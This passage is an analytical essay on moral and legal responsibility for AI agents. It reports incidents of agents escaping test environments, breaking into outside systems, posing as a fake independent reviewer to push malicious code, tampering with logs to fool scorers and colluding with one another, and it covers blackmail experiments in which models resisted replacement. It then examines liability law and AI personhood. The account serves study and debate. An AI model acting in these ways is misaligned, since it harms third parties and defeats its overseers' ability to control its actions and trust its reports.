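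Most of the 19 actions belong to one episode. Mythos 5 searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and chose a project that it seems to have wrongly connected with its task. It proposed a change containing malicious code, looked up the people who maintained the project, and invented identities to press one of them to accept the change. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who quotes AISI's longer technical report, somebody warned publicly that the change contained malware, and the agent denied it. The agent then planned to wait a few minutes before posting from a second account, to make the second post look independent. It used the second account to report that the code was clean, and the first to thank the second for its "independent verification".

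According to AISI, the agent also edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

### Was the deception intended?

The agent's goal was to solve the exercise, and it had a plan. It worked out who could approve the code and, like HAL, changed its methods when someone objected. Its use of a second account is also a clearer case of deception by Dennett's test than the dog's scratching at the door, because the agent invented the trick for the occasion and wrote down what it wanted readers to believe.

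AISI calls the deception a by-product of pursuing the task. This is true in the sense that nobody asked for it and the agent didn't value deceiving people for its own sake. But deception can still be intentional when it is only a means to something else. A burglar who tells a porter that he has come to read the gas meter intends to deceive the porter, even though he does it only to get inside.

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues offer a way to make the distinction exact in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024). Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if the outcome is part of its reason for acting, so that it could have acted differently, at no loss, if something else had guaranteed the outcome. Let π be what the agent did, π′ something else it could have done, and X an outcome of π. The agent intended X if, for some π′,

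EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with X fixed as it would be under π).

EU is expected utility, or how well the agent expects its goals to turn out, given its beliefs about the world. If this is true only when several outcomes are fixed together, the agent intended all of them, as long as none could be left out.

The agent intended the maintainer's false belief that an independent person had checked the code, because if the maintainer had been certain to believe this anyway, the agent could have skipped the second account and lost nothing. The time the maintainer wasted was a side effect, because the second account would have been just as useful to the agent if that time had been certain to be wasted anyway. Investigators can test whether a model intended an outcome by rerunning the model in a situation where that outcome is already certain and seeing whether it still acts.

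This definition doesn't require consciousness or any grasp of why lying is wrong, so it would not satisfy Searle, who would say that the agent had no real intentions. Under this definition, what an agent intends also depends on what it believes. If Mythos 5 took the maintainer for a character in the exercise, it intended to deceive a character rather than a person.

### Agents that knew they were cheating

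A larger incident at OpenAI is clearer evidence that agents can know they are breaking the rules. OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Between 8 and 13 July, agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They took over parts of its systems and downloaded four private collections of code.

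OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents were leaving one another messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks impossible to solve in the permitted way. They were trying to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them.

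The agents' instructions clearly restricted them to one specified weakness in the target software. METR found that they realised the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined in because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information, and one called such a contribution altruistic.

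The agents gave some weight to one another's success, even when it reduced their own, which a paperclip maximiser would not do. But they apparently gave the company they were attacking too little weight to stop. Their use of the word "unethical" is weaker evidence of moral understanding than it looks. As Levy says of psychopaths, someone can know what other people call wrong without treating that as a reason not to do it. If the agents did understand the word, though, they don't have the excuse of moral ignorance.

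They also tried to hide what they had done. At least a fifth of the agents in METR's data showed clear interest in tampering with their own records, and about 7% of the records contained false entries, all of which were small tests. In every case METR saw, the agent's stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI likewise found little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers, and the agents discussed their tricks openly in reasoning that OpenAI could read. Fooling a scoring program is less obviously a lie than inventing a reviewer to fool a maintainer, because the program may have no beliefs. But people rely on the scores, so a successful trick would have misled them.

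METR's findings warrant caution. The records were so long that the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, read most of them. METR saw no sign that Sol had lied to them but could not rule it out. They also noticed that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, which may have made the agents' behaviour look better than it was.

### Did the model know that the people were real?

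AISI can't yet say when Mythos 5 understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. AISI's evidence so far is mixed.

Mythos 5's behaviour on GitHub fits an innocent mistake, recklessness or a deliberate attack on a stranger, and these deserve very different amounts of blame. Suppose, similarly, that an actor fires what he has been told is a prop gun, and it kills someone. If he had no reason to doubt what he was told, he caused the death but isn't to blame for it. If he saw that the cartridges looked real but told himself they were just convincing props, he was reckless. If he knew the gun was loaded, he may be a murderer. All three cases would look the same to the audience.

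Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The company had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. Anthropic judged at the time that the break-ins were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models had believed their targets were simulated.

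Anthropic (2026) later added a fourth incident and revised this judgement. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said about them.

In the worst of the four break-ins, Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site where programmers download code. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked a password or similar credential, which Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's database. Early on, Mythos 5 had written that doing this on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the internet it could see was simulated. When security scanners installed the software, it treated them as a scripted part of the simulation.

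In one of several tests of this belief, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly recognised only about 1% as real during the incident. Mythos 5 could therefore read the evidence correctly, but it seldom did so while it had a task to finish.

Anthropic also stopped the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect anyone real. Just after settling on its plan, the model said they might in up to 88% of its answers. By the time the model published the software, it almost never said so. It was about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that the model's operators would not read.

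In a further experiment, Anthropic added signs that the target was real. The share of reruns in which Mythos 5 said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about 45% of the time with or without those signs. It abandoned its original route completely only when it received an explicit message that the machine was live on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

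If a person had behaved like this, people would suspect wilful blindness. Rosen and Zimmerman blame someone for acting in ignorance only if that person knowingly did something wrong earlier. Mythos 5's decision to go on when it still admitted that people might be hurt could count as such a wrong. But the model made these admissions when Anthropic questioned it afterwards, and its answers changed with the wording of the questions. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Tools that read its internal activity gave hints of unstated doubt, but Anthropic considers these inconclusive, partly because one of the tools can produce false readings.

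There is also a less sinister explanation, which is that Mythos 5 seems to continue whatever it has just been doing. When Anthropic reminded it which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped at once in 90% of reruns. If it had taken three more steps since the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. This makes the model harder to blame, because Fischer and Ravizza's test requires an agent to recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern, and a model that responds so much less to the same reason three steps later hardly shows such a pattern.

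Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly recognised that it was attacking a real company. It assumed that it had permission because the company was within reach and had nearly the same name as the fictional target. Adding proof that the company was real did not change the model's behaviour. A notice forbidding access cut the share of reruns in which it touched the company's systems from about 69% to 23%, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. So the model responded to one kind of reason, that somebody had forbidden the act. Stopping for that reason is different from stopping because the act would hurt people, and Gudmunsen would count it as deferring to someone else's moral judgement.

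Anthropic also built simulated exercises that included the temptation to deceive code reviewers, as in the AISI case. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. In roughly a quarter of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 accepted the computer systems were real but decided the people were bots or actors. It never did severe harm while stating that both were real. Everything in these exercises was simulated, so its doubts were justified, and we can't tell how it would have treated people it was sure were real.

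None of this shows what the agent in AISI's test knew. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, whereas Anthropic had told its models that they had none. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* said that the company was also analysing the AISI incident and planned an independent review with METR.

### The set-up as an excuse

AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it had to go beyond the exercise to solve it. Willison was not at all surprised that models attacked real targets under these conditions.

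An invitation to attack can be a good excuse. A locksmith hired to test an owner's locks does nothing wrong by picking them, and if he goes to the wrong house because the owner wrote down the wrong number, the mistake is mostly the owner's. But the invitation doesn't permit every method that might work. The locksmith would know without being told not to pose as a policeman to get the neighbours' keys. AISI had relied on training to give the models this kind of common sense, and says it had not previously been clear that explicit instructions were necessary.

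The faulty instructions are a weaker excuse than they seem, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly. Even an agent with an impossible task could have reported that it was impossible. The excuse is stronger if the agent had no way to give up. In Anthropic's fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but the command didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run, and also broke into a stranger's computer. When Anthropic reran another of its incidents and gave the model a way to quit without penalty, it quit every time, within four steps of losing its original target.

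Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a measure in 2018 that combines what an agent believed with what it would have cost to do something else. Let *a* be what the agent did, *a′* an alternative, and φ the bad outcome. First, find how much more likely the agent's act made the outcome:

δ = Pr(φ if *a*) − Pr(φ if *a′*), or zero if this is negative.

The degree of blameworthiness relative to that alternative is then

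δ × (N − *k*) / N,

where *k* is the extra cost of choosing *a′*, or zero if *a′* costs no more. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and it sets how much cost counts as an excuse. The larger N is, the less a given cost excuses. The agent's overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest figure that any alternative gives.

In an example with invented numbers, an agent can either post a false review or report that it is stuck. The bad outcome is that malicious code gets into a real project. If the project is real, the false review gives the code a 50% chance of acceptance, and reporting gives it none. The agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the project is real, so δ is 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05. If N is 100 and the extra cost of reporting is 20, the degree of blameworthiness is 0.05 × (100 − 20)/100, or 0.04.

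Suppose the agent's evidence should have made it 80% sure that the project was real. The measure can use the beliefs an agent ought to have had. In that case δ becomes 0.4 and the blame rises to 0.32, eight times as high as before. This is why it matters so much whether Mythos 5 was reasonable to believe it was in a simulation. If faulty instructions raised the cost of giving up from 20 to 60, the blame would fall by half, to 0.16.

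The result doesn't depend on whether the code was accepted, so the maintainer's alertness doesn't reduce the agent's blame. But somebody has to decide how bad failing a test is for a machine, and whether that harm should be weighed against a risk to strangers at all. Using the measure also means assuming that the agent can be blamed. Even Psychlops, the creature that understands only tasty food, would get a score if it could estimate probabilities.

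The people who ran the tests also have excuses to consider. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also had no system for monitoring the runs in real time. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, and Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July while it checked for similar cases. By the time AISI's agents attacked the GitHub project, between 25 and 28 July, the general danger of letting such agents reach the internet was public knowledge, even if nobody could have predicted fake reviewers.

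OpenAI had its own earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to agents probing the company's internal network. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test and decided that they didn't need to stop it. A week later, they found that agents had taken over an internal service. They closed the gaps they knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, one day before the agents found another way out. These warnings weaken any claim that nobody could have foreseen trouble, although the staff's response shows that they weren't indifferent.

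Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, notes that nobody has ascribed the unauthorised actions at OpenAI and Anthropic to any particular agent, whether the company or the developers who set up the tests. Fourie thinks such actions are increasingly hard to attribute to particular people. This is true of the invention of a second reviewer, which no human chose, but much less true of the decision to give the agents an open connection and leave them unwatched. People can be morally responsible for that decision without having foreseen exactly what the agents would do, whatever their legal liability.

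### Blackmail and role-play

The summer's incidents resemble experiments that Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). In the experiments, 16 models from several developers managed email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and several other developers' models did much the same. The models often wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then went ahead.

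The experimenters had deliberately left the models few other ways to keep their positions. A common objection is that the scenario, with its affair and its deadline, reads like a thriller, so a system trained to continue text will continue it with blackmail. In a 2023 article in *Nature*, Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued that we should understand conversational models as playing characters. On this view, the model that blackmails the executive doesn't want to survive, just as an actor playing Macbeth doesn't want to be king.

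Shanahan and his co-authors didn't find this reassuring, because a model that plays a desperate character and can send real emails may do as much harm as a desperate person. Role-play affects blame more than danger. An actor playing Macbeth isn't guilty of murder, because he knows that nobody is being hurt. If he kept stabbing after seeing real blood, being in character wouldn't excuse him. So this objection, too, depends on whether the model knew that real people were involved.

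What models say about whether a situation is real is a poor guide to what they believe. When Lynch and colleagues told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the scenario was a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested. In Anthropic's 2026 exercises, however, models did severe harm only when they said that something was fake. One explanation is that "this is a test" suggests in the blackmail scenario that somebody is watching to see whether the model behaves well, but in a hacking exercise that the targets are there to be attacked. In both cases, the model may be saying what fits the task without having a settled view about whether it is being tested.

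The events on GitHub are harder to dismiss as contrived, because the maintainer was not a character invented for a test. But they are weak evidence of how models generally behave. In 2025, researchers at AISI itself, led by Christopher Summerfield, compared studies of scheming AI with the 1970s research on whether apes could learn language, which relied too much on striking anecdotes. The fake reviewer is another striking anecdote, which shows that a model can deceive a stranger to finish a task, but AISI accepts that it can't yet say how likely this is in other settings.

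### How far this is from a takeover

None of these agents gained anything close to decisive power. A volunteer maintainer stopped the plan in the AISI case by refusing to approve the code, and the public site removed Mythos 5's malicious software within about an hour. The damage was far below the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth claim. Anthropic found no sign in its incidents that a model had any goal beyond the exercise, or that models were working together.

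The OpenAI agents came closer in some respects. They acquired passwords, wider access and one another's help, and they looked for ways to tamper with the evidence against them. Bostrom predicted that agents with a wide range of goals would seek resources in this way. But the OpenAI agents sought these things to get a test score, and there is no evidence that they meant to keep them afterwards. The attack faded after many of their runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not discover, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents the next day.

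People kept the ability to stop the agents, but they were slow to use it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own systems only on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, and took another day to connect the two. It then shut down the research model and locked away the files needed to run it. A takeover would require agents that could prevent this and had some reason to continue after the test. AISI still thinks several of the attempts it caught came close to succeeding, because an alert human stopped them, and no technical barrier would have reliably stopped a more capable agent.

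## How the law treats an AI that acts on its own

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on a test, and lawyers disagreed about whether anyone had committed a crime. If an OpenAI employee had done the same thing, prosecutors could have charged the employee. A prosecutor has to name a defendant and, for most serious crimes, prove what the defendant intended or knew, even if philosophers leave open whether such agents are to blame.

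### Who intended the break-in?

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Each of its offences combines an act with a state of mind. These are the ones that might fit the break-ins:

| Provision | Act | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Entering a protected computer without authorisation and obtaining information | Intent to enter |
| (a)(4) | Entering without authorisation to further a fraud | Knowledge, and intent to defraud |
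| (a)(5)(A) | Transmitting code that causes damage | Knowledge of the transmission, and intent to cause damage |
| (a)(5)(B) | Entering without authorisation and causing damage | Intent to enter, and recklessness about the damage |
| (a)(5)(C) | Entering without authorisation and causing damage and loss | Intent to enter |

A "protected computer" is in practice almost any computer connected to the internet. The acts would be easy to prove, since OpenAI has admitted that its agents got in and took private data. But every offense in the table also requires somebody to have intended or known something, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the break-in.

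A company has no mind of its own, so American courts usually attribute to it the intent of employees who were doing their jobs. That works only if some employee had the intent. OpenAI's engineers intended to run a test. The agents intended to break in, at least by the definition Ward and colleagues propose, but they aren't employees. The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* that the company would be liable if a human employee had done it. For now, the law treats an AI agent very differently. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, says in Tucker's *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) that an agent's intention would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies".

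Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, a client alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, see a possible case under (a)(5)(B). A company that switches off a model's safeguards, tells it to exploit software and leaves it connected to the internet might be disregarding a known risk. But recklessness is enough only for the damage under this provision, as when someone deliberately enters a stranger's computer to look around and recklessly crashes it. The access itself must be intentional, and a company that recklessly lets a program escape has not intended to access anyone's computer.

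Cohen and colleagues also cite the case of Robert Morris, a graduate student who released a self-copying program in 1988. It spread through university, government and military computers and unintentionally crashed many of them. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, although the program had spread without further direction from him. But Morris wrote the program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI tried to contain its agents, though it did so badly. The firm's other example, a 2021 civil case about a Porsche software update that caused unintended damage, has the same weakness, because Porsche chose to send the update.

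The prosecution's best argument would probably be about what OpenAI did after its first warnings. If a company knew its agents were breaking into outside systems and kept running them, it could hardly say that it didn't intend the next break-in. OpenAI's staff had seen agents attack the company's own network, which is evidence of carelessness but doesn't show that they knew agents were breaking into outside systems.

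AI agents cannot be defendants. Federal offences apply to "whoever" commits them, and Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain in *Operational Agency* that federal law defines this word to include companies and associations as well as individuals. An AI system is property. Courts have held that whales and dolphins lack standing to sue under environmental statutes and that an AI system cannot be an inventor under patent law, and Mukherjee and Chang expect the same reasoning to apply to an AI system charged with a crime. They add that a machine that isn't sentient cannot have *mens rea*, which Semler would dispute. Even if Semler is right, a court could not try an AI system, because the definition of "whoever" would still exclude it.

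Britain has a similar gap. A basic offence under its Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires intent to secure unauthorised access. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) asks whether Parliament should make it a crime to release a dangerous system recklessly or negligently.

### Carelessness and defective products

To prove recklessness, an American prosecutor would usually have to show that the company knew of the risk. Ryan Calo, another law professor in eNCA's article, uses a stricter test, under which the company would have to be substantially certain that the crime would happen. Lawyers often call that knowledge rather than recklessness. Calo doubts that a criminal case would succeed.

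A civil claim is easier. The plaintiff has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, and for negligence doesn't have to show that anyone knew of the danger. It is enough that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a harm of a foreseeable kind. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea of reasonable care as a formula. A defendant is negligent if

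B < P × L,

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the harm. Suppose live monitoring of a series of tests would cost $200,000 and would prevent a break-in that would cost other people $10 million. If the chance of the break-in is 5%, the expected harm is $500,000 and leaving out the monitoring is negligent. If the chance is 1%, the expected harm is only $100,000, and it isn't. These figures are invented, but they show why the first company to lose control of its agents has a better defence than the second. Calo thinks it will be much easier to prove that such an incident was foreseeable "now that it's begun to happen".

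OpenAI might say in its defence that its rivals test their models in much the same way. Judge Learned Hand rejected a similar defence in 1932, in a case about two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, and few other tugs had them either. The court still held the owner liable, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

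Strict liability goes further, because even a careful defendant has to pay. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at a software company, suggested to Tucker that an AI developer might be like the owner of a tiger who put no lock on the cage. In most American states, though, the owner of an escaped tiger has to pay for the injuries it causes even if the cage had a good lock, because keeping a tiger is dangerous however careful the owner is. One of the main disagreements about civil liability is whether courts should treat advanced AI like tigers or like ordinary machinery.

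Product liability is another form of strict liability, though it is less strict in practice. When a complaint is about a product's design, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which is much of what they ask in a negligence case. Product liability also mostly covers products that somebody has sold or distributed. The models that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, so negligence fits that case better.

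### Charges and lawsuits

In June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Attorney General to prioritize hacking cases that involve AI, but the order was aimed at people who use AI to break into computers. At a congressional hearing in September, FBI director Kash Patel said the bureau should pursue those who create rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", and shouldn't punish people who lawfully created a model that a criminal then altered. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would be a target under the first standard. The second case doesn't describe them either, because no criminal had altered their models.

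The Attorney General, Todd Blanche, said his department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke the criminal law. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, thought the department could use existing statutes against a company that tested its agents recklessly, and might want to make an example of such a company. The FBI had announced no investigation as of 24 September, when Tucker reported these comments. No criminal charges over the break-ins are publicly known.

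Hugging Face's chief executive said in August that the company wouldn't sue OpenAI "at this time". Fifteen Republican attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). California, whose attorney general is a Democrat, subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it on 16 November.

The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two civil claims against OpenAI, neither of which requires proof that anyone at the company wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face. One is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, an old legal category for activities that unreasonably endanger or obstruct the public. The other is that it broke the state's unfair competition law by misleading people about how safely it tested its models. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging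 Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 for each violation, the surrender of profits and a court order to stop the harm.

The state dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", but it also says that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably". Both claims can be true, because OpenAI could have foreseen an attack without foreseeing its target. The state alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, which, if true, would have made an attack easier to foresee. OpenAI's spokesman told Boone that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026), but if every lab knew about the problem, any of them would find it harder to claim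 that it came as a surprise.

### Keeping humans liable

The simplest reform is to stop people from using an AI's independence as an excuse. California did this with AB 316, which took effect in January 2026. In civil cases, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still use other defences, such as that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that someone else was at fault, so the law doesn't make developers liable for everything their systems do.

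The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes it easier to win such a case. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. If the maker withholds relevant evidence, the court must presume a defect, and it may do the same if the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult. A court also has to consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. The maker of Matthias's lift, which learned to leave an executive waiting, therefore couldn't escape a claim just by pointing out that the lift had changed since it left the factory.

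Hugging Face could not have claimed under the directive, because only individuals can, and only for harms such as injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data. OpenAI also had not put its test models on the market. Makers still have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect.

Some American proposals deal more directly with agents that break into computers. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill in October 2026 that would make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Murphy says executives could go to prison. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), an operator would be liable if it knew that an agent would recklessly cause damage, and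 a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. This would fill the gap in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because prosecutors would no longer have to find a human who intended the break-in. It would also allow criminal punishment for negligence, which Danaher thinks retribution can't justify unless the negligence is gross.

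The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). A clause like this suits the break-ins well, because the company's lack of intent would support the plaintiff's case instead of the company's defence. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes another bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Neither bill was law at the start of December.

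### Reading intent from behaviour

Even if the law holds humans liable for what an AI does, courts must still decide which humans. Mukherjee and Chang imagine a user who asks an AI system called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot builds smaller agents, called ScraperBots, which copy huge amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the bots. The user asked only for a report, and the developer can say that it supplied a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses.

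Their proposal, Operational Agency, would have courts examine three features of an AI system's operation, each as evidence about something that the law normally looks for in people:

- **Goal-directedness** stands in for intent.
- **Predictive processing** stands in for foresight.
- **Safety architecture**, meaning the system's built-in protections, stands in for the care that a reasonable person would take.

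The court would then draw a graph of who influenced what, from the developer to the user, including any other AI systems, and use it to divide liability among the humans and companies. The machine would remain property. Mukherjee and Chang call their method a legal fiction and do not think the machine is conscious or culpable.

The agent that invented a second reviewer on GitHub illustrates the method's uses and limits. Its plan was plainly directed at getting the malicious code accepted, and it predicted that a second account would look independent. Those two features are evidence about the agent, but they don't show that AISI, the British institute testing it, wanted anyone to be deceived. If anything, the more of the plan an agent works out for itself, the less we can infer about its makers' goals from its own. The third feature is better evidence about the humans, since AISI chose to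 switch off the model's filters and give it open access to the internet.

Goal-directedness would be better evidence if humans had shaped the goal. Suppose a landlord's pricing software reliably punishes any competitor who lowers the rent. Its makers may have designed it to do this, or noticed the behaviour and kept it because it was profitable. In either case, the behaviour would lead investigators to a human choice.

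Without some such method, blame may fall on the nearest human, whom Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged the safety driver, who eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. Mukherjee and Chang treat this as a case of a person being held liable regardless of how much control they had. The example is imperfect, because police found that the driver had been streaming a television show. Still, Uber's decisions about the car were relevant to the death, even though the company wasn't charged.

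### Making the AI a legal person

The other possibility is to make the machine a legal person, so that people can sue or prosecute it. A legal person does not have to be human. Companies are legal persons, and in 2017 New Zealand gave the same status to the Whanganui River.

That year the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually treating the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. The proposal was mainly about compensation, and the same resolution discussed compulsory insurance. In 2018 more than 150 experts in law, robotics and ethics objected in an open letter. They argued that if robots had the status of natural persons, they would acquire human rights, such as a right to dignity or citizenship. They also rejected the company as a model, because there are always humans behind a company to represent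 and direct it.

The first of these arguments is weak, since a legislature can choose which rights to grant. The Whanganui River, for example, is a legal person but not a citizen. The argument about companies is stronger. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant explained in 2017 how humans could abuse the arrangement. A firm could make each of its riskiest agents a separate legal person with a thousand dollars in the bank. If an agent then did a million dollars' worth of damage, the victims could sue it but would collect almost nothing. The Commission never proposed electronic personhood, and in 2020 the Parliament itself said there was no need to give AI systems legal personality. Some American states have ruled it out by statute, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024.

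It would also be hard to decide which entity was the new legal person. After the attack on Hugging Face, a court could have treated each agent, each of the two models, or the whole group as a person. Most of the agents had stopped running before OpenAI knew about the attack.

Does making a machine legally responsible imply that it is morally responsible? Fourie thinks not, and separates the two using Kant's distinction between legality, which concerns how people's outward conduct fits together, and morality, which concerns their motives. He also distinguishes legal personhood from legal agency, the capacity to create rights and duties by one's own actions. A newborn baby can inherit a house, so it is a legal person, but it can't sign a contract to sell it. Fourie combines the kind of agency with whether the agent is human and whether it is an individual or a group, and sorts the eight results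 by how widely scholars accept them:

| Agent | Legal agency | Moral agency |
|---|---|---|
| Individual human | Conventional | Conventional |
| Group of humans, such as a nation | Contested | Contested |
| Non-human group agent, such as a company | Conventional | Contested |
| Individual non-human, such as an AI system | Controversial | Controversial |

The company's row shows that legal agency can be settled while moral agency is still in dispute. Courts have long fined companies, though philosophers still disagree about whether a company can be blameworthy. Fourie thinks it unlikely that any AI system is a moral agent, but he would consider legal agency for one whose behaviour nobody can trace to a particular human decision. He wants this in addition to the liability of developers and owners, much as employees keep their own legal duties while working for a company. He leaves open what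 a penalty for an AI system would be, and whether it would ultimately fall on the company or its directors.

Criminal law is harder to apply to AI than compensation law, because a conviction is supposed to express blame. In 2010, the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy set out three ways to apply it. Under the first, the machine is an innocent instrument, like a child whom a thief sends through a window, and the person who used it is guilty. Under the second, a programmer or user is guilty if they should have foreseen the crime as a natural and probable consequence of what they did. Under the third, the machine itself is guilty if it did the forbidden act in the required state of mind. Hallevy thinks a machine's internal states could meet that requirement, and that courts could adapt punishments to machines, for example by replacing execution with deletion.

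Hallevy begins with the 1981 death at the Kawasaki factory. He says the robot identified the repairman as a threat to its mission and calculated that the most efficient response was to push him into another machine. But the arm had malfunctioned, and nothing suggests it could reason this way. A prosecutor could easily make the same mistake of treating a malfunction as a deliberate act, which is a good reason to demand the kind of evidence that Anthropic gathered by rerunning its models.

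In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch reach a more cautious conclusion about what they call hard AI crimes, in which a machine does something that would be criminal for a person, but no human's culpability accounts for it. They think punishing the machine could be coherent, since courts already attribute states of mind to companies. A conviction might also acknowledge the wrong done to victims and deter developers from building harmful systems. But it would require the law to treat AI systems as persons, and it might lead people to think the systems had rights. Abbott and Sarch think modest changes to existing law, such as requiring somebody to register as the responsible person for a risky system, would achieve most of the benefits with fewer drawbacks.

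### Giving an AI something to lose

A fine would not deter the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they owned nothing and were pursuing a test score. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that the law should change this by letting advanced AI systems own property, make contracts and sue. Their main reason is human self-interest, so the argument doesn't depend on whether the systems can suffer.

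They picture humans and a powerful AI system with different goals as players in a game. Each side can leave the other alone or attack it. Humans might attack by switching the system off or retraining it. In each cell of the table below, the first number is what humans get and the second is what the AI gets. The numbers are invented to illustrate the argument.

| | AI leaves humans alone | AI attacks |
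|---|---|---|
| **Humans leave AI alone** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Humans attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Salib and Goldstein think present law puts humans and AI in a prisoner's dilemma, because an AI system has no legal protection and nothing to gain from obeying the law. If humans leave the AI alone, it gets a payoff of 5 by attacking and 3 by keeping the peace. If humans attack, it gets 1 by fighting back and 0 otherwise. The AI does better by attacking whatever humans do, and the same is true of humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1, although both would prefer peace, which is worth 3 to each.

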